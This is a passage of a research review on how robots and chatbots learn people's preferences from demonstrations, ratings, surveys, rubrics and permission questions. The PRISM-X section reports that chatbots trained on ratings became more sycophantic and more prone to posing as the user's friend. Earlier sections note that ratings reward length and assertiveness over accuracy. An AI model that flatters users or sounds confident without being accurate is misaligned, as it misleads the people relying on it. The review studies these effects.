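In a test of the method, 12 people each gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. After only watching, people often misidentified the problem. On a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst trajectory to the best, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got slightly worse in the other two conditions.

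These differences are small and depend on how the software used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the software treated the new demonstrations as evidence about that feature specifically. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations made the learned behaviour worse. When all three conditions included the adjustment, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the software using information about what people were attending to.

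### Telling people what to look at

Giving another demonstration is hard work for someone who struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead. The software adjusts its starting estimates differently for three groups of features. It keeps its estimates for features the person taught well. For poorly taught features, it discards its estimates and treats any weight as possible. For features that GPT-5.2 classifies as irrelevant, it assumes weights near zero.

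It then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so it mainly shows pairs that differ on them. In simulations, this beat the standard method by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in a case where the teaching had missed two features.

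The robot can also tell the person what to attend to, for example "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The software then treats her answer as depending on that feature alone, which makes the comparison much like a direction question. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the instruction helped at first, but the results got worse after a few more questions. The software learned from the answers which way the person wanted the feature to go, but not how to balance it against the others. And because the software limits the overall size of the weights, the other weights had to shrink as the weight on the named feature grew. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction to more features as the software learns, but they haven't yet tested this.

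In their user study, 12 participants each answered 10 comparisons in each of eight tasks. The better starting estimates and the instruction each improved what the robot learned by about the same amount, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The instruction also reduced participants' reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

However, the researchers assigned the preferences, telling participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. They also showed participants three example trajectories before each round of questions. They simulated the poor demonstrations that the robot started from and always had it name the feature those demonstrations had missed. The score measured how closely the learned behaviour matched the researchers' reward function, so a participant who didn't mind a mug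 passing close to a laptop would have lowered the score by answering honestly.

The four goals specified directions but not weights, which participants had to guess from the examples. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without being told where to look. These comments suggest that if a robot tells someone to focus on the laptop, she may start answering as though laptops matter a great deal to her. In earlier experiments, the way researchers asked a question changed how much weight people gave each feature. The study couldn't measure this risk because the researchers had already decided that the laptop mattered, so the change would have looked like success.

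### Assigned preferences and people's own

When researchers assign participants their preferences, they know the right answer and can score what the robot learns. They can also test whether people understand a question and whether the software can use the reply. But participants who have just been told what to want can't discover that they were wrong about it, or have a preference that is still unformed.

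When a study asks about people's own preferences, there are no known correct answers to check theirs against. Basu and colleagues instead asked people to choose between the resulting behaviours in new situations. A stronger test would also compare each person's answers about features with weights inferred from their separate choices. Psychologists have done this with choices of homes, and the pilot study did it on a small scale.

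Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, also let 12 people teach a robot their own preferences. People see two scenes and are asked in which one the robot better respects a named feature, such as its distance from the stove. They can answer that there is no difference, as most presumably would if the stove is off in both. The software uses these answers to learn when a feature matters, then uses ordinary comparisons to learn how the features trade off. In simulations, it needed a tenth as many of those comparisons as competing methods. The participants wanted different things in the same circumstances, which a study can't show if it gives everyone the same goals.

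The table sorts the studies by whose preferences they used.

| Study | Date | What the question asked for | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, simulations | 2018 | The feature most responsible for a choice | Simulated |
| Basu and colleagues, 10 students | 2018 | The feature most responsible for a choice | Their own |
| Mindermann and colleagues | 2018 | Weights for a few features, with the rest fixed | Simulated |
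| Peng and colleagues, 20 people | 2023 | Whether a change to the scene should matter | Assigned |
| Peng and colleagues, 36 people | 2024 | The better mushroom on each feature, and which features were important | Assigned |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 12 people | 2025 | The scene that better respects a named feature | Their own |
| Merker and colleagues, 12 people | 2026 | Demonstrations that focus on a named feature | Assigned |
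| Merker and colleagues, 12 people | 2026 | Comparisons that focus on a named feature | Assigned |

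## What people tell language models they want, and what they choose

The robots in those studies learned from a few dozen people at most, while chatbots learn from many more. Raters read several replies to the same request and score them or pick the best. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the judgments. Either way, people judge whole replies, so if they tend to favour long ones, the chatbot will learn to write at length even if nobody asked it to.

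Users can also say what they want by answering surveys, writing standing instructions such as "be concise", and changing settings. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes settings that OpenAI announced in December 2025 for ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the options as "More", "Default" and "Less", so each menu is a direction question that starts from ChatGPT's usual style.

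### Seven priorities and 29,347 replies

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what 1,500 people said they wanted from language models and how they rated the models' answers. Participants first rated their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then talked to chatbots about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated how well the best answer had done on the surveyed qualities and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. These last ratings correlated only weakly with the survey answers.

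Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for the reason, using 1,396 of the participants and 29,347 replies to opening messages. They studied seven qualities: helpfulness, factuality, good writing, safety, a range of viewpoints, creativity, and agreement with the participant's own values. Average importance ratings ranged from 54 out of 100 for agreement with the participant's values to 90 for helpfulness. Because people can rate everything as important, the researchers used relative priorities, meaning how far each rating was above or below that person's average. This part of the study excluded the 33 people who had rated all seven qualities the same.

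A computer then measured twelve features of each reply's text. Seven were stand-ins for the surveyed qualities, and the survey hadn't asked about the other five. The researchers compared replies to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated a reply with one standard deviation more of a feature when the other features stayed the same.

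| Feature of the reply | Surveyed quality it stood for | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the message | Helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Absence of defects such as repetition | Good writing | +1.6 |
| Cautious phrases | Safety | +0.1 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the PRISM team had tried to limit its influence by telling the models to keep replies to 50 words. Later in the conversations, when participants rated two replies from the same model, the longer one still tended to score higher. Length was also more strongly associated with ratings when the participant had written a long message or raised a controversial topic. These results don't prove that people like length for its own sake, because longer replies often contain more information.

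### Counting capital letters

If survey answers are informative, people who put a quality higher on their list should reward it more. Chen and colleagues let each person's weight depend on her stated priority:

weight of quality k for person i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here βₖ is the weight for someone who rates the quality at her own average, Sᵢₖ is the person's relative priority for it, and γₖ measures how much that priority changes the weight. If γₖ is zero, her stated priority does not help predict how she will rate replies.

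With the text measures, the average γ across the seven qualities was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), so it could easily be zero. Participants who put factuality first didn't favor responses that scored higher on the factuality measure noticeably more than others did. Taken alone, this suggests that people don't know their own preferences well.

But the measure of factuality was a count of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, so a reply could score high even if its names and dates were wrong. Replies with a higher count hardly seemed more factual to participants, although longer replies did. The count of cautious phrases was just as bad a guide to whether a reply seemed safe. Someone who truthfully says she wants facts therefore has no reason to prefer replies with more numbers and capitalised words.

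Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the text measures with other participants' judgments. They divided the participants at random into two halves. For each of the 21 models, they averaged one half's judgments of how factual, safe or creative its best replies were. They then tested whether the other half's priorities predicted which models they favoured. The average γ rose to 0.93, or 0.85 when the analysis also included the text measures. People who gave factuality a high priority tended to favour models that participants in the other half judged factual.

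The result might reflect general quality, because models that seemed good in one way usually seemed good in every way. The seven sets of opinions had an average correlation of 0.92 across models. To check, the researchers paired each priority with opinions about the wrong quality, such as a priority for safety with opinions about creativity, and the average γ fell to −0.06. When they instead removed what the seven opinions had in common, the average γ was 0.29, still clearly above zero. The survey answers therefore contained some information about specific qualities, though even 0.93 is less than one point on a 100-point scale.

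So the text measures gave a weak result at least partly because they didn't match what people meant. People said what they wanted in abstract terms, and the software measured the wrong concrete features. The mismatch may not explain the whole difference, because an average of many people's opinions is also more reliable than a word count from one reply. Chen and colleagues tried an intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features to predict how a reply would strike readers. It gave 0.42, but they couldn't distinguish it statistically from either of the others. They also added the comparison between measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

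### Confident replies seem more accurate

People can know that they want accurate replies and still misjudge which replies are accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked factual errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the replies themselves.

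Crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive replies. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious replies. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although this could be partly because good replies sound more confident.

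Hosking and colleagues found something like the halo effect too. They sometimes showed raters a reply that the same model had written for a different request. Such a reply should score low on relevance, but the request doesn't affect whether its statements are true. Raters still marked it as less factual.

A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour confidence, even if every rater had truthfully said that accuracy mattered most. To correct this, someone would have to check the facts, because asking raters again how much they care about accuracy wouldn't help.

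### Asking for shorter answers

PRISM participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used simple rules to find requests about length in these comments. They found that 7 percent of participants asked at least once for shorter replies, and 24 percent asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

These requests predicted how much weight people gave to length. In the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter replies in all her other conversations would give length 6.2 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it. That difference would cancel the average preference for longer replies, though hardly anyone asked so consistently. Using only requests from earlier conversations reduced the difference to 3.5 points, still clearly different from zero. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about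 the weight they gave to length.

Checks by an independent coder suggested that the rules for finding requests missed about four fifths of them, and that about a quarter of what they flagged was not a request. Oddly, requests had no detectable relation to how much length mattered in the same conversation, even though participants wrote them soon after giving the ratings. Because people were also responding to replies they had just read, the result supports asking users about length after they have seen some replies more than asking them at sign-up. It also gives some reason to expect ChatGPT's menus for emoji and lists to work better than its menu for warmth, since users can see an emoji but have to infer warmth.

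The reasons people gave for their choices were less useful for this purpose. People who said they chose a reply because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual (a standardised association of 0.55), but the association between reasons and differences in length was only 0.045. A reason about factuality was associated much more strongly with perceived factuality than with perceived creativity. However, participants gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, in similar words, about a reply they had already chosen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reconstructed their reasons afterwards. Even from an accurate reason, a developer would learn how the reply seemed to the user but not which words to change.

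### One more correct prediction in 770

People differed in how much they favored longer replies, and these differences lasted from one conversation to the next. The average weight people gave to length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer shorter replies.

But it was nearly impossible to tell who those people were, because the typical participant had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from each half of her conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02 across the twelve features. The correlation was still at most 0.04 when they simulated people with real, stable differences of the estimated size, so the low correlation doesn't show that people lack stable tastes.

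Personal information added little to predictions of which of two replies a person would rate higher. A general model that used no information about the person was correct for 65.8 percent of pairs. The researchers tried four ways of adding the person's stated priorities, and none detectably improved the predictions. Demographic information made them worse. The person's written comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770, and no other personal information did better. A more flexible general model, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

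Personal taste had little chance to affect people's choices under these conditions. The replies came from late-2023 models, and most were short. A preference about length should matter more when one reply has 50 words and another has 800, just as the weight people give to rent depends on how much rents vary.

### The same people two years later

A direct test is to build chatbots from people's preferences and ask the same people to try them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 PRISM participants about two years after the original study. During that time, the share who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 percent. Yet when participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the text, mostly in small ways. These statements were more stable than individual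 choices were over a week or two in the kidney studies, but agreeing with a general statement one wrote is easier than making the same choice again.

Each participant talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. Two were generic models, one of which had a profile of the user in its instructions. The researchers had trained the other two further on PRISM ratings. One of these learned from everyone's ratings together, while the other also learned a code for each individual.

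| Chatbot | Share of participants' first choices | Rating compared with generic | Average first reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with individual code | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| Generic with user profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

Training on ratings helped, but most of the benefit came from pooling everyone's ratings. The individual code added 1.5 points out of 100, which agrees with the small gains Chen and colleagues found by a different method.

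Two things make it harder to read the poor result for user profiles as evidence against stated preferences. First, half the participants got a profile that contained only demographics such as age and gender, while the other half got one that also summarised their stated preferences and past ratings. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between versions as minimal, but the average rating was 52 with the demographic profile and 59 with the fuller one. The generic model's average works out at about 59 too, so the fuller profile seems to have made little difference either way. Second, the chatbots with profiles wrote the shortest replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the profiles' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

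Ratings are an imperfect standard too. Training on them made the chatbots more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree) and more likely to present themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits, even among replies of equal length, though they rewarded specific, tailored content more. A user who says she doesn't want flattery and then rewards it may still have told the truth about what she would endorse on reflection. Participants found it more acceptable for an AI to learn from their ratings or stated preferences than to infer their tastes from personal data.

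### What readers say about their taste

Fiction could be a better test than short chatbot replies, which may not bring out strong preferences. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 60 readers about their reading, including how important they found 12 qualities such as rich characters and skilful language. Each reader then read 100 pairs of passages, each passage about 150 words long, and chose one from each pair. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance, so there was plenty of personal taste to predict.

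A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 percent accuracy. With 15 training choices, accuracy was about 70 percent. The best method that used survey answers reached about 62 percent. Chung and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why survey answers predicted less well: the survey may have left out what drives choices, 60 people may be too small a sample to show how answers relate to choices, or the answers may contradict the choices.

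The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers trained the more accurate model for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on the test choices, which inflates its score, especially because each test had only ten choices. A simpler model without this advantage also learned from 90 of the reader's own choices and was about 62 percent accurate, the same as the best survey-based method. But the survey-based method had also learned from other readers' choices, so part of its accuracy may reflect tastes that most readers share.

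Answers to some of the survey questions were also unlikely to predict these choices. A reader who says a gripping plot is very important may be right about novels, but a 150-word passage hardly has a plot.

### Criteria that change while people grade

Companies increasingly check AI outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A user who writes a rubric is saying which features matter to her in outputs she hasn't yet seen. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine programmers write criteria for a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other things from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to find out what their criteria were.

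Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two had required every item in the output to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require it only of most items. Another had to decide whether "#Nike" in a tweet should count as a mention of Nike. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades. An AI that measured reliability by consistency would have counted these two grades in the participant's favour.

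Later tools make such changes easier. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people reviewed the criteria that a system called Attune had drawn from examples. One participant scoring medical cases added the patient's age to a criterion about blood loss, because losing blood is more dangerous for children. These two features interact, like the two keys, and the participant noticed this only while reading a case.

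People don't always improve their criteria when they change them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that they are just reacting to the outputs in front of them. In that study, some concerns participants had listed beforehand became less common once they started reading, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Someone who grades ten rambling but accurate replies, for example, may decide that brevity matters most and forget about accuracy.

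Criteria that people write in advance can work very well when they are concrete. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of replies that were hard to judge, many of them because the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request before seeing any replies. For a walking tour for elderly people, for example, a check could be whether the plan includes rest breaks. AI judges that wrote their own checks agreed with human preferences about 58 percent of the time. Using the experts' checks raised their agreement by about 27 percentage points. Reward models that gave each reply a single score did no better than guessing.

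These experts had advantages that ordinary users lack. Two of them worked on each request independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the checks they agreed on. They were also stating what any sensible person would require of the reply, which is easier than describing a personal taste. Such requirements can be wrong for a particular user, such as an elderly person who hates stopping during a tour.

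Some preferences may be hard for anyone to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models that learned directly from texts with models that saw only how the texts scored on written criteria. Both predicted collective preferences, such as prizes, acceptances and readers' votes. Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of what could be predicted in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. AI systems had searched for these criteria using huge numbers of examples, so a person writing a rubric from memory would probably capture less.

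One way around the problem is to have people compare outcomes and let software propose the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses pairs of replies to extend human-written rubrics. The added criteria often concern evidence and practicality, or discourage padding replies with detail to get a better score. A user would still have to check that she agrees with the criteria. She may approve one that sounds sensible but had no influence on her choices, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did with the description of the messy crib.

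### Instructions or examples

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared writing instructions for an AI with showing it a few of one's choices. The choices were between lotteries, which have few features and known probabilities. In the experiment, 267 Americans chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Their bonus could depend on what the AI chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Afterwards, they made 13 new choices themselves.

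Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, then tried to predict each person's new choices. It got 65 percent right with no information about the person, 71 percent with the person's instructions, and 74 percent with their earlier choices. The last two figures amount to about 9.2 and 9.6 correct predictions out of 13. Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions, as long as they weren't easy ones in which one lottery was plainly better. A standard economic model fitted to all 13 choices did about as well as Claude, with 75 percent.

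Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words. As evidence, they had Claude write instructions for each person based on her first 13 choices. Another copy of Claude used these instructions to predict her new choices and was right 73 percent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy when given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's own and mentioned "expected value" more, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning.

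This shows that the information can be put into words. But Claude inferred it from the participants' choices, as an observer would, so the result doesn't show that the participants had it in mind and failed to write it down. Choices also had an advantage in this test because the AI had to predict more choices of the same kind. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people's choices between bets often disagreed with the prices they set, so examples of choices might have predicted prices less well.

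Instructions were least accurate for people whose choices broke the standard rules of expected utility. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory her preference shouldn't change. The researchers looked for up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and 2.6 with choices. To describe this pattern, she would need to explain that she places extra value on certainty, which an instruction like "I like a good chance of winning" leaves out.

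Choices predicted better than instructions for 46 percent of participants, instructions predicted better for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for the rest. Participants also had to say which of the two an AI should use on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted better, not significantly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most picked the one they believed was better, but they were often wrong.

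The two methods made different predictions on only about three of the 13 questions per person, so luck could easily decide which came out ahead. The results therefore don't establish that a quarter of people are better at giving instructions. On average, choices gave the right answer in 56 percent of these disagreements. If that rate were the same for everyone, choices would come out ahead for about 47 percent of people and instructions for about 31 percent, close to what Ellis and Huang found. The results for people with more reversals suggest that some of the differences are real, but for many participants there may have been no better method to recognise.

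When language models were given both a person's choices and her instructions, the two sometimes conflicted. Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of its conflicting cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent of its own.

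## What wrong answers cost an AI that plans on them

If a chatbot misjudges how long a reply its user wants, she can see the mistake and ask for another. An agent that deletes files or moves furniture may not leave her that chance. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's later steps also build on its earlier ones, so a wrong assumption near the start can spoil the whole task. A user's mistaken answers therefore do the most harm when the agent treats them as permission, such as when she says she doesn't mind a change and the agent makes it.

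### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2018 method for agents that need such permissions. In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route takes it across a clean carpet, which it dirties. On two slower routes, it moves a box and opens a door. On the slowest, it walks around the boxes but still opens the door.

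The robot divides the features of the house into three sets. It may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones, such as a priceless vase. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says she doesn't mind them changing. The software in the mushroom study did the opposite and assumed that any feature people didn't mention didn't matter.

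Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the software first finds out which answers could affect its plans. It starts by assuming that every unknown feature is free, and finds that the best plan is to cross the carpet. It then assumes that the carpet is locked, finds the best remaining plan, and continues with other combinations until no new plans appear. Only the four routes could be best. The house has another box and another door that none of these routes would change, so the robot never needs to ask about them, even though the user may care a great deal about what is in that box.

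### Choosing a question by its regret

Even the relevant features may be too many to ask about. Zhang and colleagues limit how many the robot can ask about and choose them by minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best alternative would have.

Suppose the robot already knows a safe route that takes 20 minutes. It could finish in 8 minutes if it is allowed to dirty the carpet, or in 11 if it is allowed to move a box, but it can ask the user about only one of these permissions. The table shows its regret in minutes, depending on what the user would permit.

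| Question | Only the carpet | Only the box | Both | Neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| May I move the box? | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

If the robot asks about the carpet and she would permit only the box, it takes 20 minutes when the other question would have led to an 11-minute route. Minimax regret means choosing the question whose largest regret is smallest, so the robot asks about the carpet. In general, the largest regret of a question q is

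MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

where u(q, c) is the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow after asking q, if c is the set of changes the user would permit. The maximum covers every alternative question q′ of the same size and every possible c.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose 90 percent of people let robots move boxes and only 20 percent let them dirty carpets. Asking about the box would give an average time of 11.9 minutes, compared with 17.6 minutes for asking about the carpet, but a robot using minimax regret would still ask about the carpet. The criterion makes most sense when the designer has no data on what people permit.

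Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its lead over a simpler method, which builds a question step by step without reconsidering earlier steps, was largest when there were many more relevant features than the robot could ask about.

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that starts without one. The robot keeps asking the user questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

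Suppose a robot can take two routes. Both cross a carpet, but one also requires moving a box and the other requires opening a door. There is a 50 percent chance that the user will permit crossing the carpet and a 60 percent chance that they will permit each of the other changes. A robot that asks about the likelier permissions first needs 2.24 questions on average, while one that starts with the carpet needs 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, the methods that Zhang and colleagues developed needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. In the largest of these tests, that strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

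### What the guarantee assumes

The robot in both papers never changes a feature without permission, which protects the user only if her permissions are correct. If she says "I don't mind" once, the robot moves that feature to the free set and never reconsiders it. Both papers also assume that whether she minds one change doesn't depend on the others. The simulated users always answered correctly, so the experiments measured how many questions the robot needed and how useful they were, but not how often it did something a real person would mind.

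The 2020 paper also assumes that the robot has a list of features that the user understands. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, unaware that this is a side effect. Treating unknown features as locked doesn't help here, because the state of the rug isn't on the list of unknown features.

Answers also need to be true in the situation where the robot uses them. A user who truthfully says on Monday that she doesn't mind a dirty carpet may mind on Saturday, when she has guests. The method can represent this difference only if "guests are coming" is one of its features and the question mentions it.

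### Ten permissions

A low error rate can still make a plan risky. Suppose users mind 20 percent of the changes a robot asks about, and 10 percent of their answers are wrong, whether or not they mind the change. Out of 1,000 changes, users mind 200 and wrongly permit 20 of them. They don't mind the other 800 and correctly permit 720. So 20 of the 740 permissions, or 2.7 percent, are wrong.

That is a small risk for one change. But if a plan makes ten changes, each with its own permission, the chance that the user minds at least one is

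1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

or about one in four, if the errors are independent.

The 10 percent figure is illustrative and may be too low. In the 2023 study by Peng and colleagues, people failed to reject 21 percent of the proposed changes that conflicted with goals the researchers had just given them. If users wrongly permitted changes at that rate, 5.5 percent of permissions would be wrong, and a plan with ten changes would have a 43 percent chance of including one the user minds.

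Errors may also be concentrated in some users. Suppose 90 percent of users answer every question correctly, while the other 10 percent are in a hurry and say "I don't mind" to everything. A robot asks one user about ten changes and gets ten permissions. A careful user would permit all ten only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so this user has a 51 percent chance of being one of the hurried ones. The chance that she minds at least one of the changes is about 45 percent, compared with only 22 percent if the same share of wrong permissions were spread independently across all users. A robot that gets only permissions should therefore become more careful. It could ask about something that almost everyone would mind, much as survey researchers include questions to catch inattentive respondents.

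Even ten correct permissions can add up to a plan the user would forbid, as with the two keys.

### Two unequal mistakes

In the same example, users say "I mind" about 260 of the 1,000 changes, and 80 of these refusals (31 percent) are wrong, a far higher error rate than for permissions. A wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong permission, since the robot only takes a longer route than it had to. But nobody is likely to discover a wrong refusal, because the robot never makes the change. And if every route crosses the carpet, one wrong refusal makes the robot in the 2020 paper give up the task, which could be serious if the task is fetching medicine.

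Whether an AI should act on a permission depends on how much the user would gain and how much damage could result if the permission is wrong. If a shortcut saves her time worth 1 euro and the permission has a 2.7 percent chance of being wrong, the shortcut is worthwhile only if the damage would cost her less than about 37 euros. That may cover cleaning a carpet, but not replacing an antique vase.

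Requiring a second independent permission would cut the chance of error to 0.3 percent and raise that limit to about 325 euros. But if the robot asks again only after a refusal, and takes "I don't mind" the second time as permission, users will wrongly permit 19 percent of the changes they mind instead of 10 percent. The robot should therefore double-check its riskiest permissions rather than keep questioning refusals. Asking twice helps little, though, if the user gives the same mistaken answer both times.

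### Treating answers as evidence

A robot can allow for such errors by treating an answer as evidence instead of as a rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice between options. Switching a robot off, for example, counts as choosing to have it stop rather than follow its planned trajectory. The software translates each option into robot behaviour, then learns from the choice much as Basu and colleagues' simulated car did. β again measures consistency.

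If β is infinite, the model assumes that people never make mistakes, and each answer rules out every reward function that disagrees with it. *Repair preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) describes how a single wrong answer then removes the user's true preferences from the candidates, and later questions only narrow down what is left. The paper proposes asking users how confident they are in each answer, so that the software can return to candidates that a doubtful answer had made less plausible. This works best if people are less confident when they are wrong, which the choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt.

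An AI can also assume that at most a certain share of the answers are wrong, as *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) suggests. A robot that has ten permissions and assumes that one may be wrong can't be certain of any of them, because each could be the wrong one. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) found that the more error a method allowed for, the less value it could guarantee.

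In the model of Jeon and colleagues, errors also become rarer as the stakes rise. If β is set so that people answer wrongly 10 percent of the time when the difference between the options is worth 1 unit to them, they are wrong 37 percent of the time when it is worth a quarter of a unit, and 0.14 percent of the time when it is worth 3. This is reassuring about antique vases if most errors are slips, but less so if people forget what they care about, because people in the studies by Bond and colleagues forgot important objectives too.

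### Assuming too few mistakes

Designers rarely know how often users are wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when designers assume the wrong rate. In simulated navigation tasks, software learned from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. It either assumed that β, a measure of how reliable people are, was 1 or estimated β from questions whose right answers the researchers knew. Overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it.

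Assuming too low a β, which means underestimating how reliably a person chooses the best option, only makes the software learn cautiously. If she always chooses the best option, her true reward function remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the software assumes. But if she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the software can become confident in the wrong reward function.

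The earlier permission example shows the same imbalance. If 10 percent of answers are wrong but the robot assumes 1 percent, it puts the risk of a wrong permission at 0.25 percent instead of 2.7 percent. It will then risk almost 400 euros of damage to save 1 euro of time, when it should risk no more than 37. If it assumes 30 percent, it will risk only about 10 euros and take some unnecessary detours. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

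*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found less sensitivity to this assumption, with recommendations only slightly worse when the assumed amount of noise was wrong. But it modelled errors as random shocks to how much a person values each option. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped when people were short-sighted or focused on extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the software often did much worse than it would have if given the exact bias. A single error rate doesn't describe well the mistake of an optimistic user who lets a robot carry a vase because she underestimates the chance that it will drop it.

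Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, using slippery controls that made it difficult to give good demonstrations. Estimating β improved what the software learned from those demonstrations. But to estimate β, the researchers assigned people goals and checked their answers against those goals. A company could use the same method to measure how often its users misread a question or press the wrong button, but not how often they are wrong about their own preferences, because it doesn't know the right answers. An error rate from assigned goals is therefore probably too low for questions about what people themselves want.

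### Several kinds of feedback

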